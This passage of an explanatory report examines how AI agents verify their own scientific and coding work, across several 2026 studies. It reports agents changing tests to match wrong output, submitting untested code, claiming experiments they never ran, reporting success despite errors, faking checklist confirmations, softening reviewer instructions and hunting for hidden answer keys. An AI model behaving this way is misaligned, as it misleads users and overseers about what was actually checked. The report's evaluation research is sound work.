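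Extra reasoning also had mixed effects in Litvak's tests. High reasoning effort raised the number of errors GPT-5.5 found from 66 to 71 but lowered GPT-5.4's from 60 to 56. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their models without reasoning mode, and GPT-5.5 still found 85.2% of the experimental flaws. Earlier RLVR may have helped, because turning off reasoning mode doesn't undo training.

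## How agents check scientific work that has a hidden answer key

Scientific work with a hidden answer key falls between a mathematics problem and an open-ended experiment. The evaluators know the right result, but the agent doesn't. It has to decide for itself what to check and when to stop, much as it would in real research. The evaluators then compare its result with their own, so they can find the runs in which an agent checked its work, approved it and was wrong, and see what the checks missed.

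The answer key has to stay hidden because agents may look for it. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) isolated one group of agents after some of them tried to find the reference programs during preliminary runs.

An answer key also misses bad reasoning that happens to give the right result. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in simulated physics data. In eight, the agent reached a result that looked right through incorrect reasoning that failed when conditions changed. Counting failed checks with an answer key therefore gives only a minimum.

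### Writing a program and writing its tests

Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates. A program divides the structure into small pieces, called elements, and solves equations that link the movement of neighboring pieces. The program can run without an error and print plausible numbers while computing the wrong thing, so the agent gets no more warning than it did with the leaked film reviews.

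Hamdi and colleagues gave 15 models 17 tasks of this kind, such as calculating how a thin plate bends or how metal behaves once it has deformed permanently. Each model tried each task five times, each time writing a program in a single response without running any code. The team ran the programs on fixed inputs and compared the output with that of a reference program.

Separately, the same models wrote tests for the same tasks. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program the team had prepared for it. This is the planted-error method, applied to checks that the models designed themselves. Here are seven of the 15 models:

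| Model | Successful tests | Right programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 32.9% |

The two columns measure different things, so the table doesn't show that Fable is worse at testing than at programming, and the rankings are more informative. Fable wrote the most correct programs but ranked eighth in testing. Luna wrote correct programs only about half the time, yet its tests were better than those of all 12 models from other developers. Across the 15 models, the two scores correlate at about 0.46, so models that program well tend to test better, but with large exceptions. The three models that tested best all come from OpenAI, which suggests that something in a developer's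 training matters, though the study can't show what.

Even within one model, skill at writing programs didn't always go with skill at writing tests. When Fable had all the helper functions for the plate-bending task, it wrote a correct program in all five attempts, but none of its tests succeeded. On another task, which involved the mathematical functions for a bending triangular element, all its tests succeeded but only two of its five programs were correct. A failed test may have been too lenient or too strict, and the combined score doesn't distinguish the two.

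This fits the evidence from mathematics. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain found that frontier models produced a right answer among eight attempts far more often than they could identify it.

### Programs that passed the agent's own checks

Hamdi and colleagues also let six of the models work as agents, which could run their tests and revise their programs, in two harnesses. In SimpleAgent, the model could only run Python and submit a program, and was instructed to write tests and fix what failed. OpenHands, a general coding framework, also gave the model access to files, a command line and the web.

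The six models made 1,020 attempts, and 926 ended in a submission. Of these submissions, 677 were right and 249 were wrong, so agents that chose to submit were right about 73% of the time. This rate is a rough measure of how far an agent's claim to have checked its work can be trusted on such tasks, and it varies a good deal between models.

The six models wrote correct programs more often when they could run and revise their code, succeeding in 69.6% of attempts with SimpleAgent compared with 59.0% of single-response attempts. Much of the gain came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which rose from 32.9% to 65.9%. The average for the other five models rose from 64.2% to 70.3%.

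To find out how the 249 wrong programs got through, three language models read each run and labeled the faults in its checks. They found no run without any checking. They sorted the faults into six kinds, and one run could have several:

| Fault in the check | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the program failed on a distorted mesh. |
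| Generic consistency checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and a few other general properties as confirmation that its program was right. |
| Error shared by test and program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to work out the expected results. |
| Test changed to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
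| Program changed after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the untested version. |
| Ineffective assertion | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was testing. |

A cube is a poor test of the matrix that the program uses to convert between an idealized element and the real one. If the cube is aligned with the axes, the matrix has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, so swapping its rows and columns changes nothing. A program that swapped them by mistake would still pass tests on aligned cubes but fail on skewed elements.

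Generic checks can miss large errors too. In a structural program, a stiffness matrix K gives the forces that go with each displacement:

force = K × displacement

The stiffness matrix K has to be symmetric, and moving the whole structure without deforming it has to produce no force. If a program makes every entry of K twice as large as it should be, both checks still pass, because 2K is symmetric and twice zero force is zero. But the modeled structure is now twice as stiff as it should be, so under a constant load every displacement comes out half as large as it should.

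The last row of the table is the simplest case to work through. In an invented version, a beam should move by 0.0002 mm, and the test accepts any answer within 0.001 mm of that:

| Program's answer | Error | Within 0.001 mm? | Within 1% of the right value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 mm (right) | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 mm (no movement) | 0.0002 mm | yes | no |
| 0.001 mm (five times too large) | 0.0008 mm | yes | no |
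| −0.0005 mm (wrong direction) | 0.0007 mm | yes | no |

A margin of 0.001 mm is five times the quantity being measured, so a program that always answers zero would pass. Luna's program passed its own tests but failed all six of the evaluators' checks.

Most of these faults make a check more likely to pass incorrect work. If the test and the program share an error, running the test again won't reveal it. The agent needs to compare the program's output with a result from an independent source, such as a textbook solution.

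Changing a test to fit the program is a different failure. Kimi K3's check found the error, but the agent then removed the warning. This comes closest to a performative check, because the failed result had no effect on the program the agent submitted. This failure occurred in 10 of Kimi K3's 37 wrong submissions, 9 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 59, and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26.

Late changes to the program are partly due to the harness. SimpleAgent accepted a submission if the most recent run had ended without an error message, but it didn't check that the submitted program was the one the agent had run. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, and a stricter submission rule could prevent them.

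The shares are somewhat uncertain because the three judging models gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 runs. A fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, decided the rest. The three judges' agreement was 0.61 for inadequate coverage and 0.67 for generic checks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

A bigger limitation is that nobody labeled the successful runs. Agents in those runs may have written equally narrow tests for programs that happened to be right. The 73.1% shows how incorrect programs came to be submitted, but not whether agents with broader tests submit fewer of them.

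### A separate tester

Because so many agents had missed their own errors, Hamdi and colleagues tried splitting the work between two models, a coder that writes the program and a tester that checks it. The tester gets the task description and a compiled version of the program, which it can run but not read, so it is less likely to copy the coder's assumptions. It writes tests, keeps them for later versions, and sends the coder the names of failed tests with an explanation. Only the tester can approve the submission.

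In one run, Fable was writing a program for a rubber-like material. Its first version matched a known solution for a uniform deformation to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but when Astra tried other loads and meshes, 7 of its 15 tests failed. A correction reduced the failures to four. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount. The inside of the material should have moved with it, but the inner point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests and the evaluators' hidden tests.

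The test that exposed the derivative was itself a generic consistency check. Such checks are useful for finding errors, but the failed runs went wrong because agents accepted a pass as proof that the work was correct.

To measure reliability, the team estimated how often three out of three attempts would be right. With five attempts at a task, this is:

all-three rate = number of ways to pick three right attempts ÷ number of ways to pick any three attempts

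If three of the five attempts are right, only one of the ten possible sets of three contains only right attempts, so the all-three rate is 10%. The chance that a set of three contains at least one right attempt is 100%, since only two attempts are wrong. The all-three rate matters more to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

| Set-up | Right programs | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| Fable alone, single response | 87.1% | 79.4% |
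| Astra alone, single response | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 92.9% | 88.8% |

The 88.8% rate is the highest in the study, but the comparison doesn't isolate the separate tester's contribution. Fable and Astra never worked alone with the ability to run code, so their single-response scores are an unfair baseline. For the six models that worked alone with SimpleAgent, running code raised the all-three rate from 42.8% to 55.2% on average. Fable's gain of 5.3 points and even Astra's gain of 20 could also come from running code. The team also didn't give single agents the same amount of computing and calls the experiment exploratory.

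The counts behind the percentages are another reason to doubt that success at writing tests predicts how useful a tester is. With Astra as its tester, Fable got 75 of 85 programs right, one more than without a tester. With Fable as its tester, Astra got 79 right, nine more than without one. If success at writing tests predicted usefulness, Fable should have gained more than Astra, because Astra was better at writing tests.

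Fifteen of the 16 wrongly approved programs came from two of the hardest tasks. On one of these, the triangular-element task, Fable approved a wrong program in four of five runs as Astra's tester, even though all of its tests for that task had succeeded in the separate testing track. An agent that rejects faulty programs prepared by researchers can evidently still miss the errors a strong coder makes. Hamdi and colleagues caution that the testing scores don't directly measure how well agents detect errors in their own code.

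### Evidence that agents collect and leave unused

A test helps only if the agent uses its result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents do this, in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains.

Four of the domains involved routine workflows, such as running a molecular simulation or operating a real atomic force microscope. Three required the agent to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, determining which ions a solution contains, and working out a hidden electrical circuit from resistance measurements. Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell in between. The agents did well on routine workflows when they had detailed guidance. On the broadest versions of the ion and molecule problems, even the best agents scored below 60%. When the team split tasks into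 smaller parts, the agents did best at retrieving information and progressively worse at execution, reasoning and validation.

To study how the agents reasoned, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a sample of 626 traces. It marked hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, changes of belief and commitments to an answer, and the links between them. If a piece of evidence had no link to any later judgment or hypothesis, the agent had ignored it.

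In one trace, an agent trying to identify a molecule requested a list of structures with the right formula. The list contained 20 candidates, including the correct one, but the agent then guessed structures one at a time without consulting it.

By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and left a claim untested in 53%. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

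In another trace, the agent's check exposed an error, but the agent didn't change its answer. It suspected that its molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed one from three, so the agent wrote that the molecule wasn't an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it remarked that simulations are only approximations and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

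According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, 68% is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that overlooks one of 20 results counts the same as one that overlooks all 20.

The 26% isn't a correction rate either, because it covers all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. Comparing revisions with contradictions that agents left unresolved gives a better idea of how they responded to contrary evidence:

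| Share of traces in which the agent… | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| left a claim untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The models differ too much for a single average to describe them. Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief in nearly twice as many traces as those in which it left a contradiction unresolved, while GPT-4o did each in about as many traces as the other. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, ignored evidence least often but left the most claims untested. It also produced malformed responses in 41% of its traces, which makes it harder to compare with the other models.

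### More ignored evidence in routine work

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence in 82% of routine workflow traces, 66% of synthesis-planning traces and 60% of hypothesis-driven traces. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents checked well when a task resembled their training and badly when it was open-ended.

Part of this pattern may come from the way the measure works. The more results a trace contains, the more chances the agent has to overlook one:

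chance of at least one ignored result = 1 − (1 − chance of ignoring each result)^(number of results)

If an agent has a 5% chance of ignoring each result, a trace with 18 results has a 60% chance of containing at least one ignored result, and a trace with 33 has an 82% chance. The same tendency to ignore results could therefore produce both figures if routine workflows generate more results. This would also fit the high rate for Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make the most tool calls and performed best.

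Ignoring a result also matters more in some tasks than in others. A message confirming that a simulation has finished may need no response, whereas an unexpected color in an ion test might rule out half the candidates. Agents ignored the most evidence in routine workflows but also did best there, so much of what they ignored probably didn't matter.

Untested claims were more common in hypothesis-driven traces (63%) than overall (53%), as the simple view predicts. Agents may therefore be more likely to skip tests when the problem is open, but no worse at using the results of the tests they do run.

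The labels add more uncertainty. The model that annotated the traces was also one of the three under study. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of its annotations, but that figure mainly covers the labels and links it made. Evidence counts as "ignored" when links are missing. The model's instructions were to omit uncertain links, and it processed each trace in short sections, so it may have missed evidence that the agent used much later. Links missing for either reason would make the 68% figure too high.

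The choice of models also limits the result, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and models far stronger than all three are now available. The team didn't compare any model before and after RLVR, so the study can't show whether that training changed how agents handle evidence.

Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that improving the harness won't solve the problem, because the choice between two harnesses accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained. Both harnesses were simple loops in which one model called tools, so the comparison doesn't cover harnesses with a separate tester or compulsory checks. The team also tried a stronger intervention, in which agents received the opening steps of an earlier successful run and continued from there. One or two steps improved results in routine work, but on synthesis planning and on the ion and molecule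 problems, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

Evaluators can avoid some of the problems of labeling traces by altering the evidence and observing directly whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) compares agents' answers to the same tasks when the supporting evidence is intact, missing or reversed. This comparison is similar to the reversal test for the leaked film reviews.

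Answers stayed stable when edits left the evidence intact. When the evidence supported a different answer, agents followed it in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. They often noticed that evidence was missing and reported that the data didn't support an answer, but gave the original answer anyway. Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit after the evidence for the right answer was removed.

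The agents may have had a reason to keep some of these answers, since a single contradictory file is weak evidence against a well-established result that a model remembers from its training data. But an agent that reports a remembered answer as a finding from the data has misdescribed its experiment. The results for the Claude agents are also imprecise, because they come from at most 18 tasks per benchmark, with three runs each.

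In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents also usually came across the evidence that would have separated two explanations but often failed to act on it. To find out why, the researchers took records of 43 investigations, cut each one off just before the diagnosis, and gave them to seven models. All but one of the records came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem isn't limited to models as old as GPT-4o.

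There is also good evidence that agents can learn from results. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026), Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues ran 800 replicated experiments in which agents searched for treatments that change how cells look under a microscope. An agent that received the results of its earlier choices made 53.4% more discoveries than one that relied only on what it had learned in training.

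These findings are compatible because an agent can use results to choose a more promising next experiment without having to give up a conclusion. In the studies with ignored or reversed evidence, the agent had to abandon an answer it already favored, which seems to be harder.

### Reflecting on past attempts

One possible remedy is to have the agent review its earlier work and write itself advice. Tan, Tsang and Qian tested this on a search for new materials in *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?* They used the simulated environment from *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), where an agent proposes materials, has a limited number of them evaluated, and refines its choices. The agent went through eight rounds of this process for each of 30 chemical systems and reflected on its past rounds.

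With reflection, Qwen3-30B found 4.6 more new stable materials per round, and Qwen3.5-122B found 6.5 more. The yield also tended to rise from one round to the next, which suggests that the agents were learning from their notes and not just getting lucky.

But reflection also narrowed the search. The agents concentrated on families of materials close to ones known to be stable and covered fewer combinations of elements. This helps when good materials are close together, but when they are scattered, an agent could miss some. Sometimes the agent also wrote advice and then didn't follow it, like the agent with the isopropyl ester, which noted a contradiction and ignored it.

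This is better than the result for trick questions, where models mostly repeated their original mistakes after reflecting. The materials agents had an advantage because they could learn from the environment's numerical measurement of every candidate.

### When the agent learns for certain that it is wrong

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 174 hidden equations. The agent sets the values of three to five variables, observes the result and tries to find the formula. It can ask at any time whether its hypothesis is right, so its own checks no longer matter and any remaining failures must have another cause.

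In the basic version, without worked examples, GPT-4o found 16.1% of the equations, and 19.5% when a verifier told it whether each hypothesis was correct. Qwen-32B improved from 6.3% to 8.6% with the verifier. Only three of the seven models improved consistently with it, so not knowing that their hypotheses were wrong explains only a small part of the models' failures.

The models mostly investigated poorly. Without guidance, only about 22% of their exploratory steps changed a single variable, which is the simplest way to isolate that variable's effect. The models also repeated earlier hypotheses. Qwen-32B did so in 44% of the annotated runs of the basic version.

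Guidance made a bigger difference for several models. The team combined the verifier with instructions to vary one quantity at a time and describe how each change affected the result. Llama-70B then found 24.7% of the equations, up from 12.6%, and Qwen-32B found 20.1%, up from 6.3%. GPT-4o did no better with the full guidance than with the verifier alone.

An agent has little to work with if it is told only whether its answer is right. Wu and Raghunathan found something similar in mathematics, where commenting on a mistake helped more than saying that the solution seemed wrong. The tester in the finite element study also explained what had failed and suggested causes. However, only older chat models without tools were tested on the equation task, and a current agent could fit many candidate formulas with a few lines of code.

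## How agents check their own open-ended research

Evaluators can find faults that an agent's own checks missed, even without an answer key. They can compare the agent's paper with its code and logs, or ask a scientist who has worked on the same question to review the paper.

### Fifteen unanswered questions

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers. The 15 proposals cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and as far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of them. About half are exploratory. In one, for example, the agent has to work out which experiment would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

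The scientists also stated what a follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their requirements into detailed instructions and rubrics (lists of specific grading conditions). The scientists then made 112 edits to these drafts.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions, with no time limit. Whenever an agent ended its session, the team relaunched it and had it assess its own work, until it judged the work complete or reached five rounds. The agent's self-assessment therefore largely determined when the research stopped.

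Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper, along with its code and logs, on three conditions:

- Integrity: the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- Completeness: the agent has supplied everything the task required, such as training logs and a plan written before the evaluation.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

None of the 135 submissions met all three. Only one was complete, none was sufficient, and 114 failed on integrity. The agents differed widely on integrity:

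| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Papers that claimed work the agent had not done (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 12 |
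| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 11 |

One failed item is enough to fail a paper, which makes the standard very strict. Suppose a rubric has 19 integrity items (the number of integrity rules one agent counted in its instructions) and an agent passes each item independently:

chance of passing all items = (chance of passing one item)¹⁹

If failures were independent, an agent that passes 97.8% of items would pass the whole rubric about 65% of the time, and one that passes 90.4% would do so only 15% of the time. Astra and Opus 5.5 passed the whole rubric somewhat more often than this, probably because their failures were concentrated in a few papers.

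But strict grading explains little of the overall result. Even with a pass mark of 90% of the items, 104 of the 135 papers fail on integrity, including all 90 by the six lowest-ranked agents.

An agent could find the most common faults without knowing the correct scientific result, by comparing its paper with its own files. In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68, the agent claimed work it hadn't done. The lack of a known correct result therefore can't be the main reason these faults remained.

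The agents had the kind of instructions that helped Claude Code find errors in other people's papers. The task set out the rules in advance, including that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry, but most agents still broke them.

The grading has weaknesses. Astra graded its own papers as well as the others, but the experts who helped validate the grading saw only papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and Sol, so the validation can't show whether Astra graded its own papers too leniently. Astra agreed with all 41 expert criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, but an overly harsh grader would also agree with criticisms. When Astra graded 52 submissions four times each, its integrity verdict was the same all four times for 86.5% of them.

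### Checks that were too narrow

To find out why the papers fell short, Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 runs for three behaviors. The first, lenient self-verification, was treating a limited check as proof of something broader, or accepting a result despite contrary evidence. The second, insufficient backtracking, was recognizing an unmet requirement and then documenting it or settling for less instead of fixing it. The third was narrowing the task without permission.

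| Agent | Runs examined | Lenient self-verification | Insufficient backtracking | Narrowed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 64 | 58 | 34 | 21 |

The clearest example of a lenient check comes from Fable 5. It planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings of a parameter, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one setting. Fable then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launcher instead of from the original plan, and it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. If the rest of the plan was in the launcher, the correct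 total was 45:

missing according to the checker = scheduled − finished = 41 − 41 = 0

actually missing = planned − finished = 45 − 41 = 4

The checker did run and would have caught an experiment that crashed, but it could not have caught one that the launcher had left out, because both programs used the same list. Fable still trusted the result in later reviews, so rereading the work didn't help. Some of the failed checks in the finite element study had the same fault.

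Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a study of quantum simulation. The task called for results on four benchmarks with two arrangements of qubits, A and B. The agent's script listed all eight combinations but tested only the four with arrangement B. The script printed "True", and the agent recorded a pass for both arrangements. The agent had never run arrangement A for two of the benchmarks, although the task required it, because it had argued that the results would match those of other runs, which may be right.

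In a chemistry project, Opus 4.8 searched its paper for compilation errors, leftover placeholders and a few outdated phrases, found none, and announced that every check had passed. It had earlier declared a table of molecular features complete, and noticed much later that the table listed only 17 of the 27 features. The agent then reported that reading the finished text in full had turned up nine substantive errors that its text searches couldn't find. It was able to recognize these errors, but its searches had tested only the formatting.

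The count of 58 lenient runs out of 64 is weaker evidence of poor checking than it seems. A run counts as lenient if it contains even one lenient check, and some runs have thousands of steps. Nobody counted the checks that worked, so the figure doesn't show what share of all checks were lenient. The agent also sometimes repaired the error later, as Opus 4.8 did with the missing features.

The labels also involved judgment. Opus 5, one of the models under study, proposed the episodes, and three researchers then reviewed them. The researchers agreed at once on 156 of the 192 labels and settled the other 36 by discussion.

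The 64 runs include none by Astra or Opus 5.5, which passed the most items on both rubrics, so the rate of lenient checking among the strongest current agents is unknown. It may well be lower, since Sol checked leniently in only 6 of its 12 runs, while the other models did so in all 52 of theirs.

Spending longer on a paper didn't make up for weak checking. Lee and colleagues found no relationship between how long a given agent spent on a paper and how many items it passed. Of the seven models in the audit, Sol had the shortest median time, 2.9 hours, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest, 19.5 hours.

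### Problems that agents noticed but didn't fix

In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent knew about a problem and left it in place. Sol, for instance, was developing a new way to model the forces between atoms. Its method beat the standard one when Sol held back a fifth of the data for testing, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed the target for learning from less data and did worse on all three additional metals. After many attempts to improve it, Sol based the paper on these results and checked that its experimental records were complete.

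Reporting the failure is more honest than hiding it, and a researcher might do the same. The classification assumes that an agent with no deadline should have tried another approach. Nobody has carried out these follow-ups, so it is also unclear whether all the scientists' targets are achievable. Missing a target is therefore weaker evidence of poor checking than writing a paper that contradicts the agent's own logs.

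Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to comparing agents with human researchers. They gave agents the main questions of two AI papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public. An author of each paper reviewed the agent's attempt. The team calls this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their paper.

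The first question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The second was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for GPUs. Human reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the tabular data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

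Each agent could also send its draft to a reviewing subagent, a separate instance of the model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms:

| Paper | Human expert | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
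| Personas | One measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| Personas | The writing is dense and heavily hedged | One hedged passage runs to 40 lines |
| Tables | A few failed signals don't prove that no useful signal exists | Failure with six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that there is no advantage |
| Tables | The paper makes no original positive contribution | It largely confirms what people already believed |

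The agents had good criticism but used it poorly. When a review criticized the basis of the work, they narrowed their claims and added caveats until they could describe the paper as honest. The reviews listed serious faults alongside many small ones, and the agents gave both about equal weight.

Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then decided to argue that no such detector could exist. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline but kept to that decision. One of the agents declared the project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer rejected its work again.

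The self-reviews were still too generous, mostly recommending a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. It is also unclear how well the subagent could judge quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agreement on specific criticisms is better evidence that it understood the papers' faults.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failing to find an answer, which may have pushed one towards a negative result. The team also discloses that some core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

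A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness produced many of the same failures. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The review process again rejected the drafts.

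### Opus 4.8 in both studies

The two studies seem to disagree about Opus 4.8. In *Into the Unknown*, all 15 of Opus 4.8's papers failed on integrity. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the model's two main runs that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better, and they found that it gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the evaluators counted. A table that no longer matches the code fails an integrity item even if the mismatch is an accident and makes the result look worse. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception that made a result look stronger. Their agents also had explicit instructions to double-check subagents' work. In five cases a subagent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

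Two runs are also too few to show that misreporting is rare. The studies are compatible if Opus 4.8 often makes careless claims but seldom tries to deceive. In that case, the integrity failures are mostly evidence about how well it checks its work, which is what matters to a reader deciding whether to trust the statement "I checked this".

### Claims of checks that never happened

Reports from everyday use include clearer cases of performative checking. Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He writes that on large tasks that are hard to check, the models often left parts undone, reported success and played down problems.

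Greenblatt used an exit checklist to get an agent to check its work. A program stopped the agent from finishing until the agent printed a sentence saying that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through the whole list. The checklist helped, but the agent sometimes printed the sentence without having done this, so the sentence alone was no evidence of a check.

Other incidents suggest that the agent could have found the problem, or already knew about it. Greenblatt had agents build a set of multi-step questions, and in the first version the questions themselves gave away an intermediate answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent presented a neat sample without mentioning the problem, but it identified the problem at once when he asked whether there were any issues. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw error messages, and reported that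 the task was done.

When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the agent also tended to admit that it had not. This suggests that the failures came less from an inability to check than from not checking or not reporting. But the agent's answer doesn't prove that it knew of the gap when it wrote its first report, because the question itself may have prompted a new check.

Greenblatt suspects that the training is responsible. If graders reward hard-to-check work for looking complete, a model can learn to skip the difficult parts without saying so. He also reports, with less confidence, that agents avoid testing a whole system and prefer narrow tests they can be sure will pass. Rewards for apparent success would explain both behaviors, but he didn't compare models trained in different ways.

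His account is one person's experience, and he says his use is unusual because he often pushes agents to the limit of what they can manage. People he spoke to had seen less overselling from OpenAI's coding agent. He gave about a 70% chance that, within a year, this behavior would be greatly reduced on tasks as hard for future models as his were for the ones he used. Evidence from a later Anthropic model is mixed. In its system card (a published assessment of the model), quoted by Redwood Research, Anthropic calls Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. But when given impossible tasks and clearly told not to cheat, the model still cheated about 20% of the time, about as often as earlier models.

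Greenblatt found that a separate reviewer helped, but agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews, and a persuasive write-up could convince a reviewer that the work was better than it was. He estimated that prompts and reviews designed for his particular tasks fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one.

One reader pointed to AI Village, a project that sets agents to work on open-ended goals, where agents in a hacking exercise had simply marked challenges as completed. Another asked whether similar cheating would be found in an experiment in automating safety research, and expected a lot of it as well as real progress.

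The audited runs include a similar case from Opus 4.8's chemistry project. The agent wrote, without evidence, that a control experiment had ruled out one explanation of its results while it was still waiting for the runs to finish. When they did, it noted that the outcome reversed what it had drafted and corrected the text.

### Checks that changed the conclusion

Another successful correction came from Opus 5, which was developing a neural network that solves physical equations. On a kind of boundary the network hadn't been trained on, its error was 22% lower than a comparison network's. Opus 5 attributed the gain to how its network represented boundaries, but then tested this explanation and found that both networks placed the new boundary in the same position. It withdrew the explanation from the abstract and the main text and described the cause as partly open.

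According to the audit by Lee and colleagues, even this check didn't isolate the relevant trained part of the network, so the agent's new conclusion was also too strong. Still, the agent had looked for evidence against its own explanation and changed the paper when it found some.

Fable 5 corrected a comparison that had favored its method. It had reported that its model of atomic forces ran 1.6 times as fast as the standard model, but later found that its program had used eight processor threads while the other had used one. With one thread each, its model took about 276 microseconds per atom per step and the standard model took about 297, so its model was only about 8% faster.

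In the shadow evaluations, Opus 4.8 tested its persona method against a competing method with the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim, so the agent dropped that claim. The agent working on tables investigated a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding and found a statistical error. But that check protected a conclusion the agent already held, so it doesn't show that the agent would have examined a supporting result as closely.

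All these checks tested the claim against new evidence, such as another measurement or a fairer comparison. The text searches and the 41-run checker only confirmed that the existing material was consistent with itself.

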